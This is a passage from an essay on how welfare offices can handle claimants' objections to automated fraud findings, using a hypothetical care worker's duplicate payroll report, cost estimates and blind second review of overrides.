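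| Ruth's money | She loses 95 a month for eighteen months | She loses nothing |
| Her colleagues | Each has to fight a separate false debt | The office searches for other duplicate reports from the care home |

If each telephone call costs the office 40, it spends 80 on Ruth's case, plus the cost of the advice worker. Under the old procedure, it collects 1,710 that she doesn't owe.

The changed procedure should also catch Ruth if she is hiding a weekend job in a pub. The care home would say that it had used only one payroll company, and the second report would lead the official to the pub. Ruth would keep her full benefit for a few extra weeks, and the office would then recover the debt. If she had forgotten three months of holiday cover at another home, the notice would probably remind her. In each case, the official would get the right answer without having to decide whether Ruth sounds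 honest.

### The costs of believing people more often

The most serious objection is that more ineligible people would keep their benefits. HMRC's explanation of its figures allows a rough estimate of how many. Suppose 54 per cent of the people in the 2025 rollout were ineligible, as in the pilot, and the whole shortfall from that figure came from accepting people's word by telephone. Staff would then have wrongly cleared about 3,500 families, who would receive roughly £6.7 million a year between them. That is probably too high, because the rollout also dropped the payroll check and used older travel data, which drew in more eligible people. HMRC could get a better estimate by requesting documents from a random sample of the people it cleared by telephone.

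Extra checks also take time. HMRC opened only 50 new cases a week when it relaunched the programme, and Marks expects total savings to fall below an earlier estimate of £350 million. He doesn't say how much of the reduction comes from the new safeguards. Some ineligible families will keep receiving money in the meantime, though the office can still try to recover it.

Overrides create a different problem, since two officials may treat the same objection differently, and one of them may be prejudiced. The Australian government had some reason to worry about inconsistency when it removed the override from aged care. A second official could decide a random sample of the same cases without seeing names or nationalities. This would be a better safeguard than requiring written reasons, because a biased official can always find an acceptable reason to write down. If the first official had rejected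 far more objections from foreign claimants than the second, her managers would have good reason to investigate. Checking a sample would cost much less than reviewing every case, and it would also give officials the feedback that Madva's argument relies on.

The output is sometimes more accurate than the person, so Hummel is right that some discounting is correct. Clinicians who overruled a good image classifier, for example, were usually wrong. But an office can investigate an objection without accepting it. If a telephone call costs 40 and a false debt would cost Ruth 1,710, the call is worth making whenever it has more than a 2.3 per cent chance of exposing a mistake (40 ÷ 1,710). The official therefore can have good reason to call even if she thinks Ruth is almost certainly wrong. If the debt were only 30, the call would cost more than the debt, and the office might do better to write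 it off.

That calculation works only if somebody can find out who is right. A telephone call can't settle whether the disabled man needs twenty hours of care or thirty-five. An official with an override could give him more, but the next person in his position would still start with twenty. The category itself therefore also has to be open to challenge, as Hardalupas argues about medical AI. Pooled objections could help here too. If most people in his band report that nobody can come when they need help at night, the office has evidence that the band leaves something out, even if it can't say how many hours he needs.
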